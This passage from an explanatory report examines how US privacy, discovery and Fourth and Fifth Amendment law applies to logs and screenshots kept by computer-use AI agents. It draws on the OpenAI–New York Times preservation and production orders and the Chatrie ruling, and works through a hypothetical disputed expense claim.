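New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. According to the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), the employee must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must also post it where staff can see it. The law exempts processes that manage the volume or type of traffic, don't target an individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the system. A log that ties each prompt to an employee's email address would probably not meet those conditions.

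The notice only has to tell employees that the employer may monitor any of their communications "at any and all times and by any lawful means", so someone who acknowledged it in 2022 may never hear that the company has since started keeping screenshots from an agent. The law doesn't limit what the employer collects. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 from the third onwards, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Workplace Privacy Report (2021) notes that employees have no right to sue under it, and that Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

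California comes closer to the GDPR. Since 2023 its Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees of larger businesses, such as those with revenue above about $26.6 million a year. Employers must state what data they collect, why, and how long they will keep it, and the collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Employees can request a copy of their data, which the employer must normally supply within 45 days. They can also ask the employer to correct or delete data, with exceptions. An employee accused of inflating a claim could request the agent's log, though, as in Europe, the log might expire before the employer had to answer.

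The friend has a weaker position, because the right to deletion covers information a business collected *from* the person who asks, and the employer got the friend's message from the employee's screen. California's wiretap law could help more, because it requires everyone in a conversation to consent before an outsider reads it in transit, but it raises the same timing problem as the federal Act.

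Several recent changes concern employers that use such data to judge people:

- California's privacy regulations of January 2026 require a risk assessment before a covered business uses automated processing to infer employees' performance from systematic observation. From January 2027, employers that let automated systems make decisions such as dismissals with little human involvement will owe workers notice and an explanation.
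- California's civil rights regulations have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated systems used in employment decisions for four years.
- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill on automated discipline and dismissal in October 2025. None of the three changes is aimed at a log that an employer uses only to check its agent. An employer that fed the same log into software for rating staff could be subject to all three, and in California it might then have to keep the log for four years, even if it had planned to delete it after a week.

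### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copyright infringement, and other publishers joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's records to see whether it reproduced their articles. The users whose conversations were in those records had no part in the dispute.

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's later answers didn't say whether it had done so or would do so without an order. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including data that users or privacy laws required it to delete. Three days later she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

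OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected products as ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and the developer platform for customers without zero data retention. OpenAI says the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and it lists the Edu version as unaffected too. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

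OpenAI called this a demand to keep data "indefinitely". Wang's order ran "until further order of the Court", and at the hearing on 27 May she said it was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The order was temporary, but it gave users no date by which their deleted chats would be gone. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered the many people who delete chats about their health.

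OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also required OpenAI to go on preserving data from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were. In its public update, OpenAI says that the Times "continues to demand" the older data, but doesn't mention that its own lawyers had agreed to these terms.

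OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025, although the order came in mid-May. This is probably because of its 30-day deletion period, as a chat that a user deleted in late April was still on OpenAI's servers when Wang made her order. ChatGPT agent launched that July. OpenAI normally removes the agent's screenshots within 90 days of deletion, but neither the order nor OpenAI's account mentions screenshots.

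### What OpenAI had to hand over

The chats OpenAI later had to produce came from a different set. The publishers had asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it proposed to search that sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). The judges reasoned that even chats unrelated to the articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. For safeguards, they relied on the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

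OpenAI drew the sample of 20 million conversations at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore consisted of conversations that users had left in their accounts. The firm also says it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal details. In its December 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) also objected to an order to give the same logs to the class plaintiffs. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has since complied with the ruling and that its access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

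In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. In July the publishers asked for sanctions. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI hid and destroyed evidence and misrepresented for two years what it could search. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the evidence allegedly destroyed includes chat logs. The publishers' allegations and OpenAI's account of an "invasion of user privacy" are both claims by parties to the dispute.

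The 20 million logs were at most about 0.2% of the tens of billions OpenAI held, so the court limited the intrusion. Removing private details from agent screenshots would be harder than removing them from these logs. At the miss rate of ScreenLeak's specialised detector, private details would still be visible in 940,000 of 20 million screenshots that contained them.

### What police can demand from a provider

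The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Police generally need a warrant to search a private computer. To get one, they must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime there, and specify what they want to search. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people may lose this protection for information they have given to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

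*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they were so revealing and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to Google's Location History, which users have to switch on. Police investigating another robbery had obtained data on phones near the bank, including two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data. The majority rejected both arguments. Google had pressed users to turn the feature on without telling them how often it would record them. The Court compared the resulting record to a personal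 journal, and to the emails, documents and photographs that users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

That reasoning fits an agent's transcripts and screenshots fairly well. Location History recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day. An agent that takes 800 screenshots a day produces a similar number of records, and a screenshot can show the text of a message as well as where someone was. The government could reply that nearly everyone needs a phone to take part in modern life but hardly anyone needs a computer-use agent. Lower courts have also been reluctant to go far beyond location data. According to Fallon, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That decision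 came before *Chatrie*, which left other important questions to lower courts, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI transcripts or agent screenshots, so a provider can't be certain that police need a warrant for them. Even a ruling that required one wouldn't protect everything a screenshot shows. The bank has its own record of the €164 payment, and the 1976 decision that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect customers' bank records still stands.

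The Fourth Amendment also doesn't govern private lawsuits. In January 2026 Stein ruled against OpenAI partly because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given it their data. *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument about voluntary sharing six months later, but that ruling restrains the police and wouldn't by itself have kept the 20 million chats from the publishers.

### A log on the person's own computer

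Storing the log on the owner's device can prevent police from getting it from the provider. Google moved Location History to users' devices in July 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court notes that Google says it can no longer answer warrants of the kind used against Chatrie. Police would have to identify a suspect first and then get a warrant for that person's device. An agent's local log gives the same protection only if the provider hasn't kept the screenshots it processed.

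Police may not need a warrant to search a laptop that an employer owns. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), a federal appeals court held that an employer could consent to a search of an employee's work computer.

The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, can also limit whether police may make a suspect unlock an encrypted device. Many courts treat telling police a password as testimony because it reveals what is in the suspect's mind. Prosecutors answer that if they can already show that the suspect knows the password, unlocking the device tells them nothing new. New Jersey's highest court accepted this argument in 2020, while Indiana's and Pennsylvania's have refused to compel suspects to unlock devices or disclose passwords. Federal appeals courts have also reached different results on fingerprints. One allowed police to use a suspect's thumb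 to unlock a phone in 2024, and another held in 2025 that making a suspect unlock a phone that way violated the Fifth Amendment. Whether police can make a user open an archive like Recall, which opens with a face, fingerprint or PIN, could therefore depend on the court and on how the user signs in.

Splitting the key among three parties could weaken this protection, because police might get the two shares they need from the employer and the independent body without asking the suspect for anything.

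### Who could get the expense record

Suppose the hotel claim leads to a dismissal and a lawsuit in an American court, or to a police investigation for fraud.

| Where the record is | Employer | Employee | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's own laptop | By agreement, or through the lawsuit | Already has it | Consent or a warrant, though encryption may stop them |
| Employer's laptop or server | Already has it | Through the lawsuit, or a data request in California | Employer's consent or a warrant |
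| Provider, employee's private account | Usually by asking the employee through the lawsuit | By exporting it, if still available | Probably a warrant to the provider |
| Provider, employer's business account | Through its account, if the product allows it | Usually by asking the employer through the lawsuit | Employer's consent, or a legal demand to the provider |

In a lawsuit, each side can normally demand relevant records that the other controls. Getting them directly from a provider is harder, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications and storage services from giving the contents of messages to private litigants. Courts have not settled how that rule applies to providers of computer-use agents. The publishers' demands were harder for OpenAI to avoid because they had sued OpenAI itself.

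If nobody made a log, there is none to demand, and American courts generally don't require a party to create one afterward. The court would have to rely on the expense site's entry, the receipt and what the employee and others remembered. The same applies if the log expired before anyone had reason to expect a dispute.

Once a party should expect a lawsuit, it has to take reasonable steps to keep relevant records. If it doesn't, and the data can't be recovered elsewhere, a judge can remedy the harm under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the missing log before telling a jury to assume it was unfavourable to that party. An employer whose seven-day replay expired before finance noticed the €164 would probably face no penalty. If the employer had accused the employee of fraud on day three and then let the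 replay expire, the loss would be much harder to justify.

The provider's copy may last slightly longer. If finance queries the claim after three weeks and the provider deletes screenshots after 30 days, about nine days are left to secure them. Police can require a communications or storage provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, without first going to a judge. The employee has no such power and would have to ask the employer in writing to keep the log, or ask a court to order it, within those nine days.
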